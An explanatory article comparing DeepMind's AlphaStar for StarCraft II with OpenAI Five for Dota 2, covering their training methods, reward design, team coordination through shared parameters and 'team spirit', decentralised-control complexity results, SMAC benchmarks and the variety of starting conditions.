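# AlphaStar and OpenAI Five compared: team coordination, strategic variety and game difficulty

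## What are the two games, and what did each laboratory build?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are programs that learned to play competitive video games well enough to beat professionals. DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II. OpenAI, in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five for Dota 2. The projects overlapped in time, used many of the same techniques and produced their best-known results within a year of each other. It is still hard to judge which was the greater feat, because the tasks and training differed. AlphaStar played one-on-one matches, while OpenAI Five played a game between two teams of five. AlphaStar began by copying human games, whereas OpenAI Five began by acting at random. The laboratories also differed in which portions of their games they took on.

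### A game of StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game from the American company Blizzard Entertainment. Two players start at different places on a map, each with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, soldiers, or research that improves the soldiers. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, reduce winning to four steps: gather resources, put up buildings that can produce an army, produce the army, and destroy every building the opponent owns.

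Much of the strategy is economic. Spending resources on workers gives a player more to spend minutes later, but leaves the base thinly defended until then. Soldiers can win the game at once, though the player may gain nothing from them if the opponent holds out. The order in which a player makes the first buildings and units, called the *build order*, largely determines the opening strategy. Players call managing the economy *macro* and controlling individual units in a fight *micro*. A good player does both at the same time, and may have hundreds of units to control.

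Before the game, each player picks one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. The races have different units, buildings and mechanics, so a Terran player plans differently against Zerg than against Protoss. Each pairing of races is called a *match-up*, and professionals tend to specialise in one race. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that unveiled the program that January, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no strategy beats all the others. A game can last from a few minutes to an hour, and AlphaStar's games took about ten minutes.

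### A game of Dota 2

In Dota 2, which the American company Valve released in 2013, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a *hero*, with its own abilities. Towers guard the three roads, called *lanes*, that connect the bases. Both sides send a constant stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called *creeps*, down the lanes towards the enemy. A team wins by destroying the *ancient*, the main building in the enemy base.

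Players spend most of the game making their heroes strong enough to do that. A hero earns gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes. Experience improves its abilities, and gold buys items that add to its powers. A dead hero returns after a wait, and until then its team fights a player short. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) remark in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a hero who struggles to kill one weak creep early on can often kill many with a single stroke by the end.

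The teams choose their heroes before play starts. In competitive games they take turns choosing, a process players call the *draft*. There were 117 heroes to choose from when OpenAI wrote up its work, and OpenAI Five could play 17 of them. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

In both games, the two sides act continuously instead of taking turns, so a program that decides too slowly misses its chance to act. A *fog of war* hides the parts of the map that no friendly unit can see, so players have to scout, remember what they saw and guess at the rest. Decisions can also take a long time to show their effects. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five picks an action every fourth frame, making roughly 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go, according to Berner and colleagues. A StarCraft II player may decide in the opening minutes which units to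 build and not find out whether the choice was sound until the armies meet.

### Policies, rewards and self-play

At the centre of each program is a *policy*, a function that takes in what the program has observed so far and returns a probability for each available action. In symbols, π(a | o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability of choosing action a after the observations o₁ to oₜ. The program draws an action from those probabilities, the game advances, and the program draws again. Both laboratories used a neural network as the policy, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. OpenAI Five had about 159 million parameters and AlphaStar had 139 million. Training changes these numbers, and apart from some routine tasks that OpenAI scripted, nobody wrote down how either program should play.

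In *reinforcement learning*, the program's parameters change through trial and error. The program plays and receives a numerical *reward*, positive when something good happens and negative when something bad does. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to better results than expected become more likely. The expectation comes from a *value function*, another output of the network, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Both laboratories used a form of this arrangement, called *actor-critic*.

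In a long game it is hard to tell which of thousands of actions deserved the credit. Many algorithms therefore discount the future: a reward n steps away counts only γⁿ as much as a reward now, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues convert γ into a span of game time, the horizon:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Here T is the time between two decisions, 0.133 seconds for OpenAI Five. At γ = 0.9993 the horizon is about three minutes. When OpenAI continued training a skilled agent from that setting with longer horizons, the agent improved, up to the longest horizons tested, which were between six and twelve minutes. DeepMind did not discount the reward for winning.

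*Imitation learning* does not need rewards. It trains the policy on recordings of human games to predict, moment by moment, what the human did next. The resulting policy plays roughly like the people in the recordings. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) notes that such a system can only be as good as its data. In *self-play*, a program plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents and its training data improve as it does.

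Fog of war also makes memory necessary, so both networks include a *long short-term memory*, or LSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means that at each step it receives the new observation along with a set of numbers it computed at the previous step. During training it learns which of these numbers to keep and which to overwrite, so it can retain information about an enemy army that is no longer visible. In OpenAI Five, the LSTM accounts for 84% of the parameters.

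### AlphaStar: human games first, then a league

DeepMind built more than one version of AlphaStar. The 2018 AlphaStar, which faced professional players that December, played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map. AlphaStar Final, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2019, plays all three races, with one network for each.

AlphaStar's training began with imitation. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a policy for each race to predict human players' actions, using 971,000 recorded games by people from the top 22% of players. They then refined the policies on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. With imitation alone, the program rated above 84% of human players on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service.

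Training starts with imitating humans because it helps with exploration. Suppose a policy has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will do worse than before, and trial and error will push it back to ground units before it learns what aircraft are good for. Finding a working air strategy by luck would require getting a sequence of thousands of steps right. A policy that has imitated humans can already build and use both kinds of unit.

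DeepMind then trained AlphaStar with reinforcement learning. The main reward, given at the end of the game, was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind added two things to it, both based on human games. In some training games, the agent was also rewarded for following a build order, or a selection of units, that a human had once used. And it was penalized whenever its action probabilities drifted away from those of the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues call this use of human data critical to the result.

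The opponents came from a *league*, a population of agents that played one another and frozen earlier versions of themselves. Some agents, the *exploiters*, were trained to find weaknesses in others. DeepMind trained twelve agents side by side for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised TPU chips, and the league produced almost 900 distinct players. The 2018 AlphaStar came from an earlier league that ran for 14 days.

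### OpenAI Five: random play, then ten months of practice

OpenAI also looked to human games at first. By August 2017 it had downloaded 5.8 million expert replays of Dota 2, and it described imitating them as a well-established place to start on the five-player game. In June 2018, however, OpenAI reported that its system began with random parameters and learned from no human replays. Berner and colleagues disclose one small exception in a footnote. During training they varied the items that heroes bought, and they drew the additions from what humans usually buy for each hero.

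In the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training, the program began collecting gold in the lanes and fighting over the middle of the map, and after several days it consistently used basic human strategies. It played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, which OpenAI intended to keep its strategy from becoming too narrow. Five copies of the network controlled the five heroes, and a setting called *team spirit* determined how much each hero shared in its teammates' rewards.

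OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method that keeps each update to the policy small, so that one odd batch of games does less damage. According to OpenAI (2019), the team had expected to need sophisticated new ideas beyond PPO but found that it needed greater scale instead. By April 2019 the program had played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota against itself.

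Human knowledge of the game entered training through the reward. Team members who knew Dota drew up a list of rewards at the start of the project and barely changed it afterwards. It had about twenty items, including 5 for a win, −1 for a hero's own death, 0.006 for each unit of gold and 6 for destroying an enemy barracks. They then subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss, and multiplied everything except the reward for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of game time. Without this scaling, rewards from the late game, when strong heroes collect more gold and kills, would have far outweighed those from the early game. The scaling also means that destroying a barracks at minute 30 brings only about 1.3, well below the reward for winning.

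To test whether the list was necessary, Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment that rewarded the program only for the final result. The program still learned to beat a hand-scripted opponent consistently, though it needed far more practice. It was far below professional strength when the experiment ended, so the result does not show whether a win-or-lose reward alone would have brought OpenAI Five to the top level.

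Hand-written rules, rather than learning, controlled the order in which OpenAI Five's heroes bought items and improved abilities, which items they kept at hand, and what the courier (a unit that carries items from the shop) did.

The training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time Valve kept publishing new versions of the game, and OpenAI's engineers kept enlarging the network and adding to what the program could see and do. Restarting after each change would have taken months, so they carried the old parameters into each new network in a way that preserved its skill, and kept training. OpenAI calls this *surgery* and did it more than twenty times. In May 2019 it began a second run, called Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game. After two months, and with about a fifth of the computation, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

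### The two projects by date

Most of these dates come from the companies' own announcements. DeepMind kept its December 2018 matches secret for a month. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) gives the date of each match.

- 4 November 2016: DeepMind and Blizzard announce that they will open StarCraft II to AI researchers. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, writes that a challenge to professionals is still a long way off.
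- August 2017: The two companies release their research tools. In the accompanying paper Vinyals and colleagues report that their first learning agents make no significant progress on the full game.
- 11 August 2017: An OpenAI program for one-against-one Dota 2 beats the former world champion Dendi on stage at The International, the game's yearly championship, as OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) records.
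- 6 June 2018: An early version of OpenAI Five beats teams of OpenAI employees and spectators. The long training run starts on 30 June.
- 5 August 2018: OpenAI Five wins two games out of three against a team that includes four players with professional experience, according to OpenAI (2018).
- 22 and 23 August 2018: OpenAI Five loses to the professional team paiN Gaming and then to a team of Chinese stars, the two matches in OpenAI's *The International 2018 results*.
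- 12 December 2018: The 2018 AlphaStar beats the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0.
- 19 December 2018: The 2018 AlphaStar beats Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest Protoss players, 5–0.
- 24 January 2019: DeepMind makes both results public. The same day MaNa beats a newer prototype in a live game.
- 13 April 2019: OpenAI Five beats OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. From 18 to 21 April anyone can play against it online.
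- 10 July 2019: Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* tells players in Europe that they may meet AlphaStar, under an anonymous account, if they opt in.
- 30 October 2019: DeepMind publishes its *Nature* paper. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that accompanies it, announces that AlphaStar Final has reached Grandmaster, the top league on Battle.net, with all three races.
- December 2019: OpenAI releases the first version of its full paper on the project.

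### What each laboratory says about the other

Both laboratories claim a first. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five was the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esport. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar was the first to reach the highest league of a widespread professional esport "without simplification of the game". Both claims can be true, because each includes a condition that the other program does not meet. DeepMind's paper reports no match against a world champion, and OpenAI Five played a simplified game with 17 of 117 heroes. In April 2019, OpenAI had already pointed out that both programs had beaten good professionals in private and then lost to professionals live, which made its win over OG the first such win on a livestream.

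Their papers also describe each other, in quite different tones. In the section on related work, Berner and colleagues present AlphaStar as closely related to OpenAI Five. They note that both systems have a hand-designed network for processing observations, an LSTM at the core and actor-critic training, then list the differences. OpenAI hard-coded some decisions, such as buying items, while DeepMind used statistics from human replays for comparable ones, such as the build order. OpenAI relied on self-play and DeepMind on a league. During training, AlphaStar's value function also received information from the opponent's side of the game, an idea that OpenAI calls promising for Dota 2.

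In the Methods section of DeepMind's *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that Dota 2 shares some of StarCraft's complexities, including hidden information and long games, and that OpenAI Five beat a professional team. They describe OpenAI Five's rewards as handcrafted. They also say that, unlike AlphaStar, it played under simplified rules with a restricted set of heroes, left parts of the game to hard-coded sub-systems, and did not have to view the map through a movable camera as a human does.

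This describes OpenAI Five accurately, and OpenAI acknowledges nearly all of it in its own paper, but it slightly overstates the contrast with AlphaStar. The point about the camera holds for AlphaStar Final but not for the 2018 AlphaStar, which took in everything visible on the map at once when it beat TLO and MaNa. AlphaStar's rewards were also partly designed by hand. In the same Methods section, Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which build-order and unit statistics to reward took knowledge of StarCraft.

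OpenAI's comparison also has a gap, probably a bigger one. It mentions the statistics from human replays but not that AlphaStar's whole network was first trained to imitate human players, which is the largest difference between the two training methods. It also omits the most visible difference between the games, which is that OpenAI Five had to coordinate five heroes while AlphaStar played alone.

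## Did OpenAI's system coordinate five players where DeepMind's had one?

OpenAI Five was only partly a team of five players. It controlled five heroes, each with its own stream of actions, while a single AlphaStar policy gave every order for its side. But the five heroes ran on the same learned parameters and received almost the same information, so they were much less like five people than the program's name suggests. MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans* (2018) credited the early wins to "five different AI algorithms" working as a team, but "different" is inaccurate because the heroes shared their parameters.

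### Five copies of one network

Every 0.133 seconds, five copies of OpenAI Five's policy network run side by side, one per hero. Berner and colleagues give the details in their appendices. For each copy, a decision goes as follows:

1. The copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game. Dota 2 shares vision across a team, so anything one hero can see reaches all five copies. Only a few inputs differ from copy to copy, such as the distance from its own hero to each other unit, a small map of the hero's surroundings, and the action it chose last.
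2. The network condenses these numbers into one list and appends a second list that identifies the hero under control.
3. After one more layer of processing, the copies share some of their data. For each position in the first quarter of the list, a pooling step finds the largest of the five copies' values and gives that value to all of them.
4. The result goes into the LSTM, the network's memory. Each copy keeps its own memory from one decision to the next.
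5. The copy computes its action probabilities and draws an action for its hero.

Naming the hero in step 2 can help the copies coordinate. Suppose two heroes can each stun the same enemy, and a second stun would be wasted. The copies draw their actions independently, so if each stuns with the same probability p, the chance that exactly one does is 2p(1−p), which is at most a half. When the network is given the heroes' identities, it can learn a convention in which one hero always stuns and the other always waits, so exactly one stun is used every time.

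It is unclear how much the pooling step matters. OpenAI added it so that each copy could respond to inputs that only its teammates receive. But OpenAI never tested the program without those inputs, and Berner and colleagues say the inputs may not be needed.

OpenAI's June 2018 announcement seems to describe a different design, a "team of five neural networks" with "a separate LSTM for each hero". The two accounts are consistent if "separate" refers to the running memory and not to the parameters. The announcement's figures support this reading. It gives the size of the program's parameters as 58 megabytes, or about 14.5 million numbers at the usual four bytes each. The LSTM had 1,024 units at that stage, and the connections from its memory back to itself need 4 × 1,024² numbers, about 4.2 million. Five separate sets would need about 21 million, more than the program's total.

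The announcement also says that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. Irpan (2018), a researcher who wrote about the project that month, had expected the game to require at least some communication, perhaps with each agent receiving the others' actions at every step, but he found five LSTMs that each chose its own actions. The pooling step in the final design comes a little closer to what he expected, because its inputs include each copy's last action. The step shares only processed observations, not the copies' memories or the actions they are about to take. OpenAI's list of major changes to the network doesn't include this step, so it is hard to say when OpenAI added it.

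Sharing parameters also helps the network learn. In June 2018 the program was playing 180 years of Dota 2 a day, or 900 years counting each hero separately, and all of it trained the same network. If the network learns to dodge a spell while playing one hero, it can use that skill when playing the others.

OpenAI scripted part of the teamwork. In human teams, the poorest players usually buy the items that serve everyone, such as wards, which reveal part of the map. OpenAI's buying script followed the same custom, assigning shared purchases based on the network's prediction of how each hero would rank in wealth at the end of the game.

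### Team spirit

When five heroes act at once, it is hard to tell whose action led to a good result. OpenAI's list of rewards deals with some of this by separating team rewards from solo rewards. All five heroes receive the full reward for a win or a destroyed barracks. The rewards for gold, experience and deaths belong to the individual hero, and *team spirit*, written τ, sets how far they spread to its teammates. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the reward used in training is:

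$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, that hero gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. At τ = 1, all five get 0.2. The total is always 1, so team spirit changes only how the credit is divided among the heroes. It has no effect on rewards given to the whole team, because each hero's own reward already equals the average.

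The setting matters most when a hero's interests conflict with the team's. Suppose a hero dies holding off the enemy, for a reward of −1, while a teammate collects 300 gold, for a reward of 1.8. The team's average is then (1.8 − 1) / 5 = 0.16. The last column of the table shows the reward of the hero that died, ignoring the enemy's rewards and anything that happens later.

| Team spirit (τ) | Hero that earns 1 | Each of its teammates | Hero that dies while a teammate gains 300 gold |
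|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.16 |

On these numbers, the sacrifice pays only when τ is above about 0.86.

OpenAI wanted to end at τ = 1, full sharing of rewards, since the aim was for the whole team to win. It started lower because full sharing makes the reward signal noisy early in training. A hero that does something useful may still get a penalty because a teammate died on the other side of the map. With less sharing, each hero gets a clearer signal about its own play and learns the basics of fighting sooner. The June 2018 announcement says that OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 over training, while the paper gives 0.3 to 1 for the long run that began at the end of that month. Rerun went only from 0.3 to 0.8 because it reached OpenAI Five's level before the planned final increase, so it did not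 need full sharing to get that strong.

Berner and colleagues also tested τ directly by training the program with different values and comparing how quickly it improved. They measured skill on the TrueSkill scale, where a random player scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The program learned fastest with τ = 0 up to a score of about 125, but τ = 0.5 was ahead by 150 and 175. They expect τ = 1 to be best later in training but did not test that.

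This is thin evidence about teamwork at a high level. The runs used an eighth of Rerun's batch size and covered about a week of early training. OpenAI's hand-scripted bot, which beats beginners but not amateurs, scores around 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. OpenAI also lacked the resources to repeat every experiment. The test measured how fast the program got better at winning, which is not quite the same as how well its heroes cooperated.

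The small experiment with a reward only for winning or losing is more informative. The whole team shared every reward, so τ made no difference. After watching the games, OpenAI's researchers judged that the program played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. Some teamwork can apparently develop from a common goal alone.

Team spirit may also explain a problem in Rerun. A powerful item called Divine Rapier falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up, including the enemy. The program got worse as Rerun's heroes began using the item, and improved again when OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned. Berner and colleagues suspect that the original run avoided this problem because OpenAI had introduced the item only after raising τ to 1, but they did not test this explanation.

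### One policy for a whole army

AlphaStar has many more bodies to coordinate, but one network commands them all. At each decision it chooses a type of action, such as moving or building, then any subset of its units to carry it out, then a target. It also chooses how long to wait before its next observation. Vinyals and colleagues have the network make these choices in sequence, so that each can depend on the ones before it. Leaving out the timing and a few minor options, the probability of an order is:

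$$\pi(\text{type}, \text{units}, \text{target}) = \pi(\text{type})\;\pi(\text{units} \mid \text{type})\;\pi(\text{target} \mid \text{type}, \text{units})$$

All of these probabilities also depend on what AlphaStar has observed so far. For OpenAI Five, the probability of a set of five actions is a plain product:

$$\pi(a^1, \ldots, a^5) = \prod_{i=1}^{5} \pi(a^i \mid h^i)$$

Here hⁱ is everything that copy i has received, including the identity of its hero. When AlphaStar sends a dozen soldiers to attack a tank, it can choose the target based on which soldiers it is sending, whereas a Dota hero's action cannot depend on the action a teammate's copy samples at the same instant. The hero's copy can respond at its next decision, a fraction of a second later, which is soon enough for most purposes.

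AlphaStar's coordination problem is different because it issues orders one at a time. AlphaStar Final could issue at most 22 in any five seconds, divided between the battle, the economy and scouting. OpenAI Five's heroes can all act at every decision step, and each copy of the network controls only one hero. OpenAI removed the few items that would have let a hero control several units.

The phrase "multi-agent reinforcement learning" in the title of DeepMind's *Nature* paper refers to the league, whose twelve learners served as training opponents, never as teammates. AlphaStar also played alone in each of its games on Battle.net. Vinyals and colleagues do describe OpenAI Five's heroes as "controlled by a team of agents".

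### Are five copies five agents?

In the theory of planning under uncertainty, the answer depends on who has which information. The theory models a single decision-maker as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The decision-maker cannot observe the state and has to act on observations that depend on it. AlphaStar playing a fixed opponent fits this model no matter how many units it has, because one policy receives all the observations and gives all the orders.

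*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a version of the POMDP for several agents, the *decentralised POMDP* or Dec-POMDP. The next state and the common reward depend on all the agents' actions together, P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) and R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), but each agent has to choose its action using only its own observations. With one agent, the model is an ordinary POMDP.

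Adding a second agent makes the worst case much harder. For a POMDP, deciding whether some policy can earn at least a given total reward in a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the same problem is *NEXP-complete* for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents. No algorithm can solve this multi-agent version in polynomial time, and any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, which grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the problem's size.

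The proof uses a puzzle that shows where the difficulty comes from. Two agents must cover an enormous grid with tiles, under rules about which tiles may lie side by side. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it. They are penalised if their two tiles break a rule. An agent who saw both squares could look up two tiles that fit. Because neither knows which square the other sees, they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only by agreeing beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid.

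Outside the puzzle, too, a single decision-maker can summarize its history as one estimate of the state of the world, but agents with separate information generally cannot, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains. The difficulty also depends on how much the agents affect each other. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that one class of these problems, in which the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, drops to NP-complete if no agent influences what happens to the others or what they observe. Dota 2 heroes do not meet that condition, because they heal, shield and rescue one another.

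The most important result for OpenAI Five is that free communication puts a team's decision problem in the same complexity class as a single decision-maker's. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proves that finding the best policies is NEXP-complete in general for a team that cannot communicate, but PSPACE-complete when communication is free, because the agents can then tell each other everything they observe and act as one.

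Because teammates in Dota 2 share vision, the five copies of OpenAI Five's network receive nearly the same 16,000 numbers without exchanging messages, and the pooling step passes on some of the rest. Only each copy's memory of its few individual inputs and the random draw of its action are separate. So although OpenAI Five is formally five agents, it is much closer to one decision-maker controlling five heroes than to five players with separate information.

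Pynadath and Tambe define a team as agents who all have exactly the same preferences. OpenAI Five's copies met that definition only once τ reached 1, because until then each was trained partly on its own hero's reward.

These results do not rank the two games. They concern the worst case and perfect play, and neither laboratory tried to compute perfect play. They also do not account for an opponent who adapts.

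### Did teamwork make Dota 2 harder?

There is a reasonable case that it did. Besides the problem of credit, a team has to discover tactics that work only if several heroes act together. A hero that starts a fight while its teammates wander off will probably die, and it may learn not to start fights. Teams can also learn to cooperate in the wrong way. At one stage OpenAI's heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight whoever came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the gold in the other two lanes.

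By the time it played OG, OpenAI Five was coordinating well, and some of the evidence comes from inside the network. OpenAI attached small predictors to each copy's LSTM to estimate whether that hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. Training these predictors did not change the main network, so they could only use information already in it. In the first game against OG, all five heroes' predictions often rose together before a joint attack. In a few cases one or two stayed low, and in the replay those heroes were busy elsewhere. Before one tower fell, OG's players arrived to defend it while all five heroes were attacking. Most of the five went after the defenders, and their predictions for the tower dropped. These examples come from one game and were chosen by OpenAI, but they look like group attacks in which each copy's memory held information about its own hero's part.

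The usual reply is that OpenAI Five never faced the hardest part of human teamwork, which is communication. That is mostly right, but shared vision doesn't fully explain it, because human teammates have that too. A person looks at one part of the map at a time and has to click on things to get the details, while every copy of OpenAI Five's model received all the available information at every step. Human players also have to tell each other what they are planning, and they need time to learn each other's habits. OpenAI Five's players had the same habits because they were copies of one model, and they had trained together, so they could settle on conventions without discussing them.

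The reply does not eliminate the problems of credit assignment and discovering joint tactics, but StarCraft II has versions of both. AlphaStar also has to work out which of its many units' moves won a battle, and a pincer attack fails if half the army arrives late. The main distinction of a five-player game would be that each player has separate information, and OpenAI Five had very little of that. The difference in player count is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had the harder problem.

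OpenAI's paper reports no comparison of its system with five networks that have separate parameters, or with one network that chooses all five actions in sequence, as AlphaStar does. These comparisons would help show how much the sharing improved play.

### Playing alongside people

OpenAI Five eventually played with human teammates instead of only copies of itself. At the April 2019 event where it beat OG, OpenAI also held a game between two mixed teams. The commentators Sheever and Blitz played on one side, Capitalist and ODPixel played on the other, and OpenAI Five controlled the remaining heroes. OpenAI had considered a cooperative match at The International the year before but assumed that the program would need dedicated training. It gave the program no such training and was very surprised by how well it did.

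OpenAI called the result a "rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans", which seems about right. Its testers said they felt supported and had learned from playing with the program. Sheever recalled that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", referring to a hero OpenAI Five controlled. A single anecdote cannot show why the hero died, but team spirit is a possible explanation, since with τ = 1 a hero's own death lowers its reward no more than a teammate's does.

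Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports OpenAI's totals for the public online event later that month. People played 35,466 cooperative games, almost five times the number of competitive ones, which shows that they liked playing with the program. The totals include a win rate only for the competitive games, so they don't show whether the program made people's teams better.

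OpenAI Five came closest to a real Dec-POMDP in these mixed games. The program could still see the human's hero but not the human's plans, which no longer came from a network with the same parameters. Its play evidently did not collapse, but OpenAI did not measure whether it adjusted to the particular person it was playing with. A strong player who ignored the human's intentions could have left much the same impression.

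### StarCraft with an agent for every unit

Other researchers have adapted StarCraft II so that each agent has separate information. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, drops the economy and keeps only small battles against a scripted opponent. Each unit has its own agent, which receives information only from within a limited distance of that unit. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still calls SMAC a standard test, explains that the learning algorithm can use the full state of the battle during training, but each agent must act on its own limited view during play.

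SMAC has 14 battles, and its agents have no explicit means of communicating during play, according to *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a successor. The largest battles have 27 learning agents, according to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In a smaller battle called "corridor", six Zealots, which fight hand to hand, have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings cannot surround them. AlphaStar could send all six there with one order, but in SMAC six agents have to block the passage together, each with only its own view of the fight.

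Each of the original battles started the same way every time, and policies that barely reacted to events could solve some of them. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) gives this as the reason for the successor, SMACv2, which randomises the units and their starting positions. In its five-a-side Terran battle, each unit has a 45% chance of being a Marine, a 45% chance of being a Marauder and a 10% chance of being a Medivac, which heals the others, according to *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper uses a newer approach, in which a large language model guides the communication between agents.

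Another recent variant, SMAC-Comm, is designed to test communication. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one of its battles, in which the learning side has ten Banelings, which explode on contact, and one Overseer, a flying scout that cannot attack. The scout's information is of little use unless it reaches the Banelings, whereas Dota 2 would have shared it with the team automatically.

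Randomised battles remain difficult. *MAGIC* (May 2026) compares six learning methods. The best, also called MAGIC, won between 83% and 98% of its games on five of the original maps but only 66.5% in SMACv2's five-a-side Protoss battle. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the PPO algorithm that OpenAI used, won 47.5% there, and QMIX, another standard method, won 36.8%. The ranking can also change with team size. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), MAPPO did better than the paper's own method with five agents but worse with ten.

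The best of these methods still lost a third of its five-a-side battles to a scripted opponent, seven years after AlphaStar was commanding whole armies at Grandmaster level. Some of the gap must come from computing power, since academic experiments like these have far less of it than DeepMind's league had. But AlphaStar also had an advantage that SMAC rules out, a single policy that received everything its side could observe and gave all the orders. OpenAI Five had most of that advantage too, because its players shared vision and parameters.

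## How much did the starting conditions vary from game to game?

OpenAI Five's games could start with 4.9 million combinations of heroes, and AlphaStar's with 36 combinations of races and maps. These counts overstate the difference in variety, because the 4.9 million combinations all draw on the same 17 heroes, whereas changing race in StarCraft II replaces every unit and building a player can make.

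### Counting the cases

Two things can differ at the first second of a Dota 2 game: which heroes are on each team, and which corner of the map each team defends. OpenAI Five's heroes came from a pool of 17 and its opponents' heroes from the remaining 12, so the number of possible pairs of line-ups is:

$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5} = 6{,}188 \times 792 = 4{,}900{,}896$$

The choice of corner doubles the number of possible starts. In August 2018 OpenAI Five could play 18 heroes, which make 11 million pairs of teams. Dropping one hero cut that number by more than half. All 117 heroes would make about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, and the smaller pool covers roughly one in 4.6 billion of them.

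The line-ups strongly affect who wins. OpenAI reports that in its August 2018 match, the program estimated its chance of winning at 95% before a game with heroes it had picked itself, and at 2.9% before a game for which the audience had picked heroes to make it lose. The starting corner matters much less. The program later gave the team in the *Radiant* corner a 53% or 54% chance before anyone had picked a hero, depending on which side picked first.

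StarCraft II games can differ in the players' races, the map and the starting positions. AlphaStar Final played all three races against all three, which makes nine match-ups if Terran against Zerg and Zerg against Terran count separately. It played on four maps: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. That gives 36 combinations of match-up and map, or 72 with the two starting positions on each map. Each race had its own network, so no network dealt with more than a third of these. An opponent can also choose "Random" and let the game pick the race. AlphaStar's inputs then include the choice of "Random" but not the race picked, so it has to scout to find out.

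The 2018 AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, Catalyst LE, with two starting positions. DeepMind said that using one race shortened training and made the results of its internal league less variable. It added that the same training method would work for any race.

### How OpenAI widened the range

OpenAI Five also began with a single lineup. In June 2018 both teams always had the same five heroes (Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich), an arrangement called a *mirror match*. The table shows how the conditions changed from then on, based on Berner and colleagues' list of matches.

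| Date | Opponents | How the teams got their heroes | Couriers per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI employees, spectators | Mirror match | Several |
| 5 August 2018 | Team including former professionals | Draft; the audience chose in one game | Several |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Draft | Several |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, Chinese stars | Preset line-ups | One |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Preset in two games, draft in one | One |
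| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Preset in one game, draft in one, mirror match in two | One |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Draft, reversed in one game | One |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Draft | One |

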